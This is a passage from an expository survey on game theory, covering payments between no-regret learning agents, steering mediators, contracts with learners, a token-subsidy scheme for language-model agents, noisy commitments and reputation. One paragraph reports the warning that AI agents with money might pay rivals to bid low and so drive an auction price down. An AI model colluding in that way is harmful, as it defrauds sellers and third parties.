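| Cooperate | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Without payments, defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both learn to defect and each user earns 1/3.

Now suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 slightly more than 1/3 whenever agent 2 cooperates. If agent 1 defects, agent 2 earns slightly more than 1/3 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting. If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 earns slightly more than 1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate. Agent 1 makes the same payment whether or not it cooperates, so it keeps defecting. User 1 earns almost 5/3 and user 2 slightly more than 1/3.

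This is a Pareto improvement, meaning that nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. User 2 gains very little, though, and would have earned 2/3 if both agents had cooperated. User 1 has no reason to bring about mutual cooperation. It could make its own agent cooperate with a heavy fine for defecting, but it would still have to pay agent 2 about 1/3 not to defect, because defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 2/3. That would leave user 1 with 1/3, the same as without payments. User 2 would have to pay even more for mutual cooperation, since agent 1 gives up 4/3 by cooperating.

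User 2 might prefer to have its own agent pay. If agent 2 paid agent 1 slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate and defected itself, user 2 would earn almost 2/3. User 1 can prevent this by having agent 1 pay M whenever it cooperates, a fine like the one in Jackson and Wilkie's contribution game. Agent 2 can refund at most M, which isn't enough to make agent 1 cooperate, so user 2 does best by paying nothing. The result is an equilibrium, except that user 1 could always gain slightly by reducing its payment. In a second equilibrium, the roles are reversed and the combined payoff is only 1, compared with 2 in the first equilibrium and 4/3 under mutual cooperation. Both users still earn at least as much as they would without payments.

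Both equilibria depend on the limit M. Without it, user 2 could refund everything user 1's agent pays and add a payment of its own.

### When users have a reason to pay

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else pays, regardless of which no-regret algorithms the agents use. They prove that many games are unstable.

One of their results concerns coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over combinations of actions from which no player could gain by switching to a single fixed action throughout. The average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of these distributions. If a finite game has such an equilibrium that gives the players a lower combined payoff than the best pure Nash equilibrium, the game is unstable. For example, suppose two agents have settled on B in the earlier coordination game, where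 each gets 1 if both choose B but 2 if both choose A. Either user can have its own agent pay a large fine to the other whenever it chooses B. That agent learns to choose A, the other learns to follow, and the fines stop. The theorem relies on some no-regret algorithms settling on B, because users whose agents would find A unaided have no reason to pay.

A second result holds for every no-regret algorithm. A finite two-player game is unstable if it has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, which is in pure strategies, and its Stackelberg payoffs depend on who leads. The quality game meets both conditions. Learning agents end up with bad service and no purchase, which is also the outcome if the customer leads, but a seller who commits to good service gets 2 instead of 1. A seller who cannot commit directly can get the same result by having its agent pay the customer a heavy fine for bad service.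 Its agent then learns to provide good service, and the customer's agent learns to buy. However, no payment policy that leads play to a single outcome can earn the seller the 2.5 available from committing to a mixed strategy.

Users can also gain by inducing outcomes that are not equilibria. Let $u_j(x)$ be agent $j$'s average payoff without payments and $w(x)$ the combined payoff. User $i$ gains by moving play to outcome $y$ exactly when

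$$w(y) - w(x) > \sum_{j \ne i} \Big[ \max_{s_j} u_j(s_j, y_{-j}) - u_j(x) \Big],$$

where $y_{-j}$ is what the agents other than $j$ do in $y$. The others have to receive at least what they could earn by best responding to $y$, and user $i$ keeps the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual defection to one-sided cooperation by agent 2 raises the combined payoff by 4/3, and the right side is zero for user 1. For mutual cooperation both sides equal 2/3, so user 1 would gain nothing.

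With two players, no equilibrium of the payment game leaves either user worse off than without payments. A user who was worse off could restore the original game by cancelling the other's payments with a refund, as in Jackson and Wilkie's model, and making none of its own. The users may not both gain, however, and third parties aren't protected, because a refund can't cancel payments that two other agents make to each other.

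### Auctions and the seller's losses

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to one bidder and 8 to another. If both bid their true values, the first wins at a price of 8 and earns 2. Earlier work by Kolumbus and Nisan found that no-regret agents already collude to some degree here, which leaves the seller with less than 8.

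Payments can drive the auction price to zero. User 1 has its agent pay a fine larger than anything at stake whenever it bids anything other than 10. When it bids 10, it pays the other agent 0.10 if that agent bids zero. Agent 1 learns to bid 10 every time. Agent 2 could win only by paying at least 10 for something worth 8 to it, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 0.10. The price is then zero, and user 1 earns 9.90. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that policies of this kind form an approximate equilibrium for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. In this equilibrium, the seller earns revenue only while the agents are still learning. The proof does not establish whether the seller keeps some revenue in other equilibria.

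For first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, the results cover mean-based algorithms such as multiplicative weights, which rarely choose an action that has clearly done worse so far than another. Without payments, agent 1 in the example wins at a price of about 8. If agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount of 4 for bidding zero, both agents spread their bids between 0 and 4. User 1 then earns 3.6 on average instead of 2, and user 2 earns 4 instead of nothing. With two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both better off and reduces the seller's revenue. Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions between agents using multiplicative weights, and the bids closely matched the predicted distributions.

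The seller's loss doesn't count against the Pareto improvement because the seller isn't a player in the payment game. Most of what the bidders gain comes from the seller. In the first-price auction, some value is also lost because the bidder who values the item less sometimes wins. This loss is at most about 9 per cent of the item's value to the first bidder when user 1 pays its optimal amount.

Competition law restricts such payments between firms, but Kolumbus and colleagues warn that agents with access to money might make them whenever it serves their objective. They point out that trading bots on blockchains already make payments that depend on others' actions. However, the bots pay to have their transactions executed first rather than to get rivals to bid low, so their use doesn't confirm the auction results.

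### An outside party that pays learners

The users in these examples pay out of their own earnings. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies an outside mediator that pays the agents from its own funds. The mediator aims to move the agents to an equilibrium of its choice while its average payment per round goes to zero. It knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, but not which algorithms they use.

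In the earlier coordination game with payoffs halved, A is worth 1 to each agent and B is worth 0.5. If both agents are at B, an agent that switches to A alone gives up 0.5, so a flat bonus for choosing A would have to exceed 0.5. Once both agents had reached A, the mediator would owe each of them that bonus in every round. If it stopped paying, they could return to B together without regret, because B is also an equilibrium.

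The mediator avoids this by making each agent's payment depend on what the others do:

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ plays its part of the target and another agent does not,} \\ \alpha & \text{if all agents play the target,} \\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ departs from the target.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that chooses A now gets 1 + α whatever its partner chooses. If it stays at B, it gets 0.5 when its partner chooses B and 0 when its partner chooses A. Choosing A is always better by at least α, so both agents learn to choose it. As they do, the mediator makes the large payment less and less often, until it is paying only α.

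The mediator still has to choose α. A small α keeps payments low, but it also means that each departure from the target adds little to an agent's regret, so the agent may depart more often. If average regret is at most r, an agent departs in at most a share r/α of rounds. Setting α close to the square root of r keeps both payments and departures small. For common algorithms, r shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds, so the upper bounds on the average payment and the share of rounds with departures shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. If the game lasts 10,000 times as long, the bound on the average payment falls to a tenth, while the bound on the total payment rises a thousandfold.

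No method can guarantee success with a fixed total budget. Zhang and colleagues prove this with agents that play the worse equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the current payments. In other rounds, the agents choose a combination of actions for which the mediator owes more than one half, so a budget of 100 pays for fewer than 200 such rounds. The regret from these rounds is too small to violate the no-regret guarantee, so the agents can spend almost all of a long game at the worse equilibrium. These agents are designed to defeat the mediator, and a fixed budget might be enough against an ordinary algorithm.

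Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually make. To draw an agent away from a bad equilibrium without also paying it at the good one, the mediator may have to offer a payment at a point that play rarely reaches, and that payment must be very large to make up for its low probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on payments per round is enough for all such games. The mediator can still steer the agents if the limit grows with the number of rounds $T$, but the guaranteed average payment falls more slowly, in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$.

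A mediator may need to give agents private recommendations as well as payments to steer them to a mixed equilibrium, because payments alone can fail even when each agent has only two actions. Adding recommendations also lets the mediator steer them to correlated equilibria.

In simulations on standard test games, including a simplified form of poker, a payment limit of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the agents exactly to the chosen equilibrium, although the proofs require much more extreme settings. The agents all used the same regret-minimising algorithm, and the researchers had computed the best equilibrium beforehand.

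### Agents that learn what to pay

The mediator's formula requires a known game and a chosen target. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) instead trained agents to learn which rewards to give. Each agent has one part that chooses its actions and another, the incentive function, that sets how much to reward the other agents based on what they do.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with the second task. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes, while the giver's algorithm looks for benefits within the same episode. Yang and colleagues solve this by calculating how the reward changes the recipient's next learning step. Suppose the recipient's behaviour depends on parameters θ and the giver's incentive function on parameters η. The recipient takes a step of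 size β in the direction that increases its own payoff $J_2$, including rewards:

$$\theta' = \theta + \beta \, \nabla_\theta J_2(\theta, \eta).$$

The giver then observes how the updated recipient behaves and adjusts η to increase its own payoff $J_1$, using the chain rule:

$$\frac{dJ_1}{d\eta} = \left( \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta} \right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta'}.$$

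The first factor measures how changing the rewards alters what the recipient learns, and the second measures how that affects the giver. The method also subtracts a cost for the rewards.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Two agents can therefore earn 9 between them. Over 20 runs, agents with learned incentives came close to this total, with one agent rewarding the other for pulling the lever. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Learners that could give rewards as an extra action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

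In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that learned an incentive function paid an ordinary learner to cooperate while defecting itself, as user 1's agent does in Kolumbus and colleagues' example. When both agents learned incentive functions, they came close to mutual cooperation. This may be because each agent's incentive function responds to the other agents' current actions and not to the agent's own, so the agent can't use it to fine itself for cooperating.

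Yang and colleagues prove convergence to mutual cooperation only for a simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Their basic method assumes that each agent knows the others' parameters and how they learn. A version that estimates the parameters from observed behaviour also solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

### Contracts with a learning agent

An employer often can't see how hard an agent works and has to pay according to results. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh et al., 2024) studies this problem when the agent learns. Suppose a project is worth 10 to the employer if it succeeds. Hard work costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent. Hard work is worthwhile for the agent if the bonus for success is above 5. With a bonus just above 5, the employer earns almost 3 per project on average, compared with 2 if it pays no bonus.

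A no-regret agent facing the same contract every round will eventually learn to work hard, but learning can take longer the closer the bonus is to 5, where the agent is indifferent. The employer might therefore offer 5.5, which makes hard work 0.2 better for the agent per round.

The employer could also cut the bonus after the agent has learned to work hard. Suppose an agent has worked hard for 1,000 rounds at a bonus of 5.5, so that hard work is 200 ahead in its accumulated payoffs. If the bonus then falls to zero, each round of hard work reduces that lead by 2. An agent that chooses by accumulated payoffs will therefore keep working hard for about 100 rounds. The employer earns 2.7 a round before the cut and 6 a round during those 100 rounds, an average of 3 a round over the whole period. In this example, the cut only recovers what the employer gave up by paying a generous bonus earlier.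 A later section covers games where a leader profits from such a lag.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a regulator that promises to refund part of a drug developer's trial costs if the drug wins approval. The developer updates its beliefs about the drug after each trial and plans the remaining trials optimally instead of learning by trial and error, so the regulator can calculate how it will respond to any subsidy. In simulations based on data about antibiotics, the scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35 per cent compared with standard trials that don't proceed in stages, so the subsidy isn't responsible for the whole gain.

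### A subsidy for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses up tokens, the units of text that determine its running cost, when it rereads a long conversation, writes detailed prompts or calls tools. Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, treats the control of this spending as a leader-follower game. At each turn, a controller sets a quality target and a subsidy α between 0 and 1. The follower then decides how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed the prompt should be and how much to spend on tools. If its choice costs T tokens, the follower counts the cost as

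$$(1 - \alpha)\,T.$$

With a subsidy of 0.3, a step that uses 1,000 tokens counts as using 700, which gives the follower a stronger incentive to use tokens on a difficult task. The subsidy only changes a number in the follower's objective, and no money changes hands. The follower is a separate model that chooses the settings, not the language model itself. Wang trained it to imitate heuristic examples of good choices, so it may not respond optimally to the subsidy.

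The main experiment compared five strategies on 60 turns each, using a language model accessed through a commercial-style interface. The best practical version of the controller used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4 per cent fewer than a cautious fixed policy. A second language model rated the quality of the controller's answers at 0.894 and the fixed policy's at 0.899. The difference was not statistically significant, but Wang notes that the experiment wasn't designed to show that quality was equal.

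The saving can't be credited to the subsidy alone, because the tested version also puts fixed limits on the three settings and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Before Wang added these limits, an audit found that about 80 per cent of this controller's choices fell in ranges associated with problems such as excessively long prompts. Wang also proves that an equilibrium exists and that errors in the simulated training environment have a limited effect, but only under assumptions that the experiments don't verify.

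Wang has also run the controller alongside working agents in a "shadow" mode, which records its recommendations without acting on them. The recommendations stay within the limits, but the records don't show whether following them would save tokens or make the agents worse at their tasks.

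## Commitments that the follower cannot observe

A commitment is unobserved if the follower can't reliably observe it when choosing a reply. For example, the seller in the quality game might sign a binding contract with its staff that customers never see. A commitment is revocable if the leader can still change it after the follower has replied. It is unverifiable if the follower can't tell whether the leader kept it, even after seeing what the leader did.

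A completely hidden commitment does not affect the follower's reply. A commitment that the leader can revoke needs a penalty for changing course, like the incumbent's contract in the entry game, even if the follower can observe the commitment better.

Cases are harder when the follower sometimes misperceives the leader's action, or can see it only by giving up a little payoff.

### A signal that is occasionally wrong

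Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two assumptions. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S (for Stackelberg) or C (for Cournot). The leader picks the row.

| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is the quality game with different payoffs, where S is good service for the seller and buying for the customer. Adding 3 to all the seller's payoffs, and to the customer's payoffs from bad service, turns one game into the other. This doesn't change either player's best responses, so the strategies derived below also apply to the quality game.

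C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so if they move simultaneously, both play C and get 4 each. If the follower sees the leader's action, it plays the same action, so the leader plays S and earns 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which reports the wrong action 1 per cent of the time. Bagwell's argument then runs as follows:

1. In a pure equilibrium, the leader plays one action for certain, and the follower correctly expects it.
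2. Either signal can follow either action, so no signal contradicts the follower's expectation.
3. The follower revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which leaves a probability of one unchanged. If it is sure of S and sees c, it concludes that the signal is wrong.
4. The follower has only one best response to the action it expects, so it gives the same reply to both signals.
5. The leader's action therefore has no influence on the reply, and the leader does best to choose as it would in simultaneous play.

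If both players expect S, for example, the follower plays S even after seeing c, so the leader can switch to C and earn 6. The only pure equilibrium is C and C, in which the follower ignores a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time. The same is true for smaller error rates, and Bagwell concludes that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage.

The size of the error rate doesn't matter because the argument requires only that the follower can see S when the leader has played C. With perfect observation, a follower that expects C and sees S has to abandon its expectation. Both players choosing C is still a Nash equilibrium if the follower plans to answer S with C, but subgame perfection excludes it because C is not a best response to S. With noise, the follower is never certain which action the leader took, so subgame perfection no longer excludes this plan.

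### An equilibrium close to full commitment

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) argues that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. It shows that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

To find it, let the leader play S with probability x, and let the signal be wrong with probability ε. A follower that gives S a probability of μ expects 3 − μ from playing S and 4 − 3μ from playing C, so it prefers S when μ is above one half. After signal c, Bayes' rule gives

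$$\Pr(S \mid c) = \frac{x\varepsilon}{x\varepsilon + (1-x)(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which equals one half when x = 1 − ε. At that value, the follower is willing to mix after c, and it strictly prefers S after s.

Let q be the probability that the follower answers c with S. The leader is willing to mix only if its two actions earn it the same:

$$3 + 2\,[(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon q] \;=\; 4 + 2\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q], \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

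With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader plays S with probability 0.99, the follower answers c with S about 49 per cent of the time, and the leader earns about 4.99. Because the leader occasionally plays C, c is equally likely to come from a real C or from a misreported S, so the follower has a reason not to dismiss c as an error. The risk that the follower answers c with C keeps the leader from playing C more often.

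In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computed every equilibrium of this game at the same error rate and found three. In the remaining one, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and earns about 4.01. The equilibrium close to full commitment exists when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and the leader still earns about 4.88 in it when the error rate is 10 per cent.

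The result extends in part to games with more players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small noise can eliminate some subgame-perfect outcomes, but that in generic games at least one remains close to an equilibrium outcome of the noisy game.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing among equilibria selects the one close to full commitment. The main argument for the equilibrium in which both players choose C is that it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by departing from it alone. In the equilibrium close to full commitment, each player is indifferent between the strategies it mixes, so it has no incentive to mix them in the proportions the equilibrium requires.

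Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied where populations of players end up when they gradually adjust their behaviour. One of their models is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Multiplicative weights with small steps behaves much the same way. Under the replicator dynamic, play that starts near C and C moves to it, and the range of such starting points doesn't shrink to nothing as the noise goes to zero.

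Near the other equilibrium, play can cycle without settling. If leaders nearly always play S, followers do slightly better by ignoring c. Leaders then gain by playing C, followers start to respond to c again, and leaders return to S.

In finite populations with rare random changes of strategy, Oechssler and Schlag find that C and C is the long-run outcome if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that means more than 100 players. The exception among their models is a process in which players who revise their strategy choose an exact best response to the other population's current behaviour. As the noise vanishes, this process leads to the equilibrium close to full commitment from almost every starting point. It assumes that players know this behaviour exactly, which Oechssler and Schlag consider unrealistic. The outcome for learning agents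 may therefore depend on the algorithm and on where play starts.

C and C also requires the follower to be almost certain of the leader's action before it sees the signal. Suppose the follower initially gives S a probability of 2 per cent, and the signal's error rate is 1 per cent. If the follower sees s, Bayes' rule raises the probability of S to 67 per cent, so it should answer with S. It should ignore the signal only if the probability it initially gives S is smaller than the error rate.

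Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, argue that a follower free to ignore the leader's action will respond to it only if the information is valuable to the follower. In a pure equilibrium with known payoffs the information is worthless, because the follower already knows what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers are always at least slightly unsure of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so commitment rarely loses its value in practice. But by the calculation above, slight doubt preserves that value only if the noise is even smaller.

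The doubt can come from the leader's private information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a model by Maggi in which the follower doesn't know something that affects the leader's choice, such as the leader's costs. Different types of leader then choose different actions, so the follower has a reason to heed the signal, and the leader regains most of its advantage even in pure equilibria.

Oechssler and Schlag, citing work by Adolph, report that mistakes by the leader can have the same effect. If a leader that intends C plays S by accident 2 per cent of the time, a follower that sees s has the same 2 per cent doubt as in the earlier example. A learning leader that tries actions at random deviates in this way deliberately. If the leader departs from its usual action more often than the signal errs, the follower should believe the signal.

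Kim questions the use of Bayes' rule, citing evidence that people depart from it more when events are rare. He proposes equilibrium concepts that require the follower to apply the rule only to signals that are likely enough under the expected strategy. A follower that expected C and saw a very unlikely signal s could then believe the signal.

Commitment suffers less when the follower sometimes sees nothing than when it sometimes sees the wrong action. Suppose the follower sees the leader's action perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know whether its action will be seen. If the follower expects S, the leader earns 5 from playing S. Playing C earns it 4 if the follower sees the action and 6 if not, which averages 6 − 2p. S is therefore part of a pure equilibrium as long as p is at least one half. In a different game, used by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer,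 the threshold is three quarters. Perfect observation half the time can thus support a pure commitment that a 99 per cent accurate signal can't, because a follower that sees the action perfectly can't dismiss it as an error.

### What people did with noisy signals

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They chose money payoffs that gave the game the same equilibria as Bagwell's. In the sessions with noise, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal on the outside would be true. Followers replied before opening the envelope. Everyone kept the same role throughout and met a new partner each round.

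Three sessions had 20 pairs and five rounds, with error rates of 0, 1 and 10 per cent. Because behaviour was still changing at 10 per cent, Huck and Müller ran another session with 11 pairs and ten rounds.

| Error rate | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | Both play S, all rounds | Both play C, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
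| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Inexperienced leaders behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted when the noise was easy to notice, but experienced ones did not. In the last three rounds of the longest session, the same two leaders made every choice of C, and they said afterwards that it seemed less risky. Without noise, the share of leaders playing S never approached 100 per cent, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom with a simple task. In the version published in 2000, they report results for four noise levels and again find no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

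The pure equilibrium requires followers who see s always to answer with C, but they did so only about 8 per cent of the time. Huck and Müller suggest that experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium, and their last-round data can't rule this out. But over all rounds with noise, followers answered c with S in only 14 of 102 cases, while the mixed equilibrium implies about 40.

A simpler explanation, which Huck and Müller also give, is that followers treated the signal as if it were the action. With Bagwell's payoffs and a 1 per cent error rate, a leader facing such followers earns 4.98 on average from S and 4.02 from C, so it should always play S. The followers' habit is then a mistake, but a small one, because they answer a misreported S with C in one game out of a hundred and lose 1 each time. This gives them little chance to learn better.

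The players also knew who had moved first, which could have helped them coordinate on the leader's preferred outcome. Müller's *The quality of the signal matters* reports further evidence that the signal's quality, not knowledge of the order of moves, explains the results.

Experiments on games with more actions support the theory less strongly. In *Noisy leadership* (Güth, Müller and Spiegel, 2006), followers either saw the leader's quantity perfectly or saw nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their quantity, as the theory predicts, but they gained less than predicted. *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010), a survey of such experiments, calls the Stackelberg prediction nearly perfect in the noisy two-action games. It reports that results in the noisy game with 20 quantities per player are much like those in experiments without noise, where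 leaders usually produce less than the theory predicts and followers produce more. The gap between prediction and behavior in the larger game may therefore have little to do with how well followers observe the leader.

### When looking has a price

A follower may be able to see the leader's action perfectly, but only by paying for an audit or spending time on an inspection. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies a follower that decides whether to pay to observe the leader's action. In a pure equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it won't pay to confirm it. The leader's action then doesn't influence the follower's reply, so the leader again chooses as in simultaneous play.

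With a finite number of actions, a mixed equilibrium can restore the leader's advantage. Suppose looking at the leader's action in Bagwell's game lowers the follower's payoff by k, and the leader plays S with probability 1 − k. A follower that doesn't look plays S and forgoes 1 whenever the leader has played C. Looking avoids this loss, which averages k, so the follower is indifferent and willing to look half the time. The leader then earns 5 from S, and either 4 or 6 with equal probability from C, so it is willing to mix. It earns as much as it would if the follower could look for free. This works only if k is below one half, because the follower's average gain from looking, before subtracting k, is never more than that.

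Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games with a continuous range of actions even this possibility disappears. The quantity duopoly illustrates why. Suppose the follower looks with probability z and otherwise produces a quantity that averages b. The leader's expected profit from producing q₁ is

$$z\,\frac{q_1(12-q_1)}{2} + (1-z)\,q_1(12 - q_1 - b).$$

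For any z and b, this curve has a single peak, so the leader has one best quantity and no reason to mix. The follower can work out that quantity, so it has no reason to pay to look, and z is zero. Both firms then produce 4.

A cost of 0.01 for looking therefore reduces the leader's profit from 18 to 16 and raises the follower's from 9 to 16. The follower gains because the leader knows that the follower won't look. In the price duopoly, where the follower benefits from being led, the same cost reduces both firms' profits to 32 each.

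This result depends on the follower being able to predict the leader's action exactly. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value in a quantal-response equilibrium, where players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. Because the leader can make mistakes, the follower can learn something by observing its action. The experimental evidence fits this model better than it fits exact rationality. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, leaders kept their advantage when the cost of observing their action was low and lost it when the cost was high.

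### Promises of a mixture

The seller's best commitment in the quality game is to provide good service half the time. Even a customer who learns the quality of every service after buying it can't verify this commitment from a single purchase, because it allows for bad service.

The seller also has a reason to cheat in every round in which the customer buys and a coin toss calls for good service, because providing bad service would earn the seller 3 instead of 2. Players in a mixed Nash equilibrium, including the one in Bagwell's noisy game, have no such reason to deviate because they are indifferent between the actions they mix.

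Suppose the seller promises a rate of p₀ = 0.5 but provides good service at a rate of p₁ = 0.4. A customer who buys then gets 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 from staying away. A customer who wants to detect this by counting good services, with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction, needs about

$$n = \left( \frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1} \right)^{2} \approx 265$$

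independent observations. The number 1.645 is the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, beyond which 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies on one side. The customer would infer a breach if fewer than about 120 of the 265 purchases brought good service. By then, the seller would have gained about 26 by cheating, and the customer would have lost 53 compared with staying away.

Smaller breaches are harder to detect and can earn the seller more before it is caught. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.45 takes almost 1,080 observations, over which the seller gains about 54. A customer who reassesses the evidence after every purchase and stops once it is strong enough can roughly halve the average number of observations needed.

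The seller can make its promise easier to check by promising a higher rate of good service. If it promises good service 60 per cent of the time, a customer can distinguish this from 40 per cent after about 65 purchases. The seller then earns 2.4 per round instead of 2.5. The 60 per cent rate is also the robust commitment from the earlier section for a follower that may misjudge its payoffs by up to 0.2, so the same margin protects against both problems.

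These figures assume that the service on each purchase is an independent draw. A seller could provide good service exactly half the time and still cheat by giving bad service on large orders, where doing so saves the most. Customers who each buy only a few times would also have to pool their records.

A no-regret learner doesn't need to test the promise, because it responds only to the service it has received. If the seller keeps to a rate of 0.4, the learner will eventually buy rarely, but it may make hundreds of bad purchases first.

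A public random draw would make individual breaches visible. Suppose an independent body draws a number after each customer has paid and before the seller provides the service, and the seller must provide good service if the number is even. The customer still can't predict the service when deciding whether to buy, so the seller keeps the benefit of mixing. Bad service after an even number would prove a breach from a single purchase, provided others can verify what service the customer received.

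## Reputation, contracts and readable programs in place of verification

A seller that can't show customers a binding commitment may still persuade them to buy. It can build a record of good service, hand the decision to a manager or a published program, or sign a contract that someone else enforces.

| Substitute | What the follower must observe | What enforces the promise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
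| Reputation | The leader's past behaviour | The loss of future business | The leader is impatient or its record is noisy |
| Delegation | The delegate's incentives | The delegate's own interest | The leader secretly changes the incentives |
| Readable program | The code, and that this code is what runs | The computer that runs it | Nobody can tell what the code will do, or the owner replaces it |
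| Contract | The terms | A court, a platform or another third party | The enforcer is missing or the terms leave gaps |

### A reputation among short-lived customers

Suppose the seller in the quality game meets a new customer every day, and each customer knows how the seller behaved on all earlier days. Customers believe with probability 0.001 that the seller is a "commitment type", which always provides good service. Otherwise, they believe it is an ordinary seller, which provides good service only when it benefits from doing so.

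Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that this slight doubt guarantees a very patient seller nearly the payoff of 2 it would get by committing to good service. The guarantee holds in every Nash equilibrium because an ordinary seller can always imitate the commitment type.

The proof, which Manea (2016) sets out in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, counts how often customers can be surprised. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that customers give to the commitment type on day $t$, and $\pi_t$ the probability that they give to good service that day from either type. If the service is good, Bayes' rule gives

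$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{\mu_t}{\pi_t}.$$

A customer refuses to buy only if $\pi_t$ is at most one half, so every refusal followed by good service at least doubles $\mu$. Days on which customers buy can't lower $\mu$ as long as service stays good. After nine refusals, $\mu$ has risen from 0.001 to at least 0.512, so every later customer expects good service with probability above one half and buys. At most nine customers can therefore refuse, though they need not be the first nine. If the initial probability were one in a million, the limit would be nineteen.

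In the worst case the first nine customers refuse, and the seller earns nothing from them and 2 from everyone else. If profit tomorrow is worth δ times as much as profit today, the seller's average payoff is at least 2δ⁹. This bound is 1.83 for δ = 0.99 but only 0.77 for δ = 0.9, which is less than the 1 it can get by always giving bad service. The guarantee is useful to this seller only if δ is above about 0.93.

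The argument also requires customers to learn what service the seller chose on days when nobody bought. If the seller provides service only after a purchase, customers observe nothing after a refusal, $\mu$ stays at 0.001, and every customer may refuse. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can then look the same to the opponent. A seller in this position might have to pay its first few customers to try the service.

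The argument depends on customers being short-lived, because such customers buy whenever they expect buying to be better that day. A customer who returns every week might turn down a seller that provides good service 51 per cent of the time, even though buying is slightly better than staying away, in the hope of getting a better rate. Counting surprises limits how long a customer can doubt the seller, but not how long it can bargain. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) point out in *Maintaining a Reputation against a Long-Lived Opponent* that most earlier work assumed a completely short-sighted opponent. They study one that looks ahead but is less patient than the leader.

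Reputation can also replace a commitment to a mixed strategy. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine extend the guarantee to cases where opponents see only outcomes that depend partly on chance. If those outcomes statistically identify the leader's strategy, a very patient leader gets close to its full Stackelberg payoff in generic games. In the quality game, the seller could earn nearly 2.5 on average, provided customers give some probability to a type that provides good service slightly more than half the time. Customers would not need to verify that rate, which they cannot do from any single purchase.

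### How noise wears a reputation away

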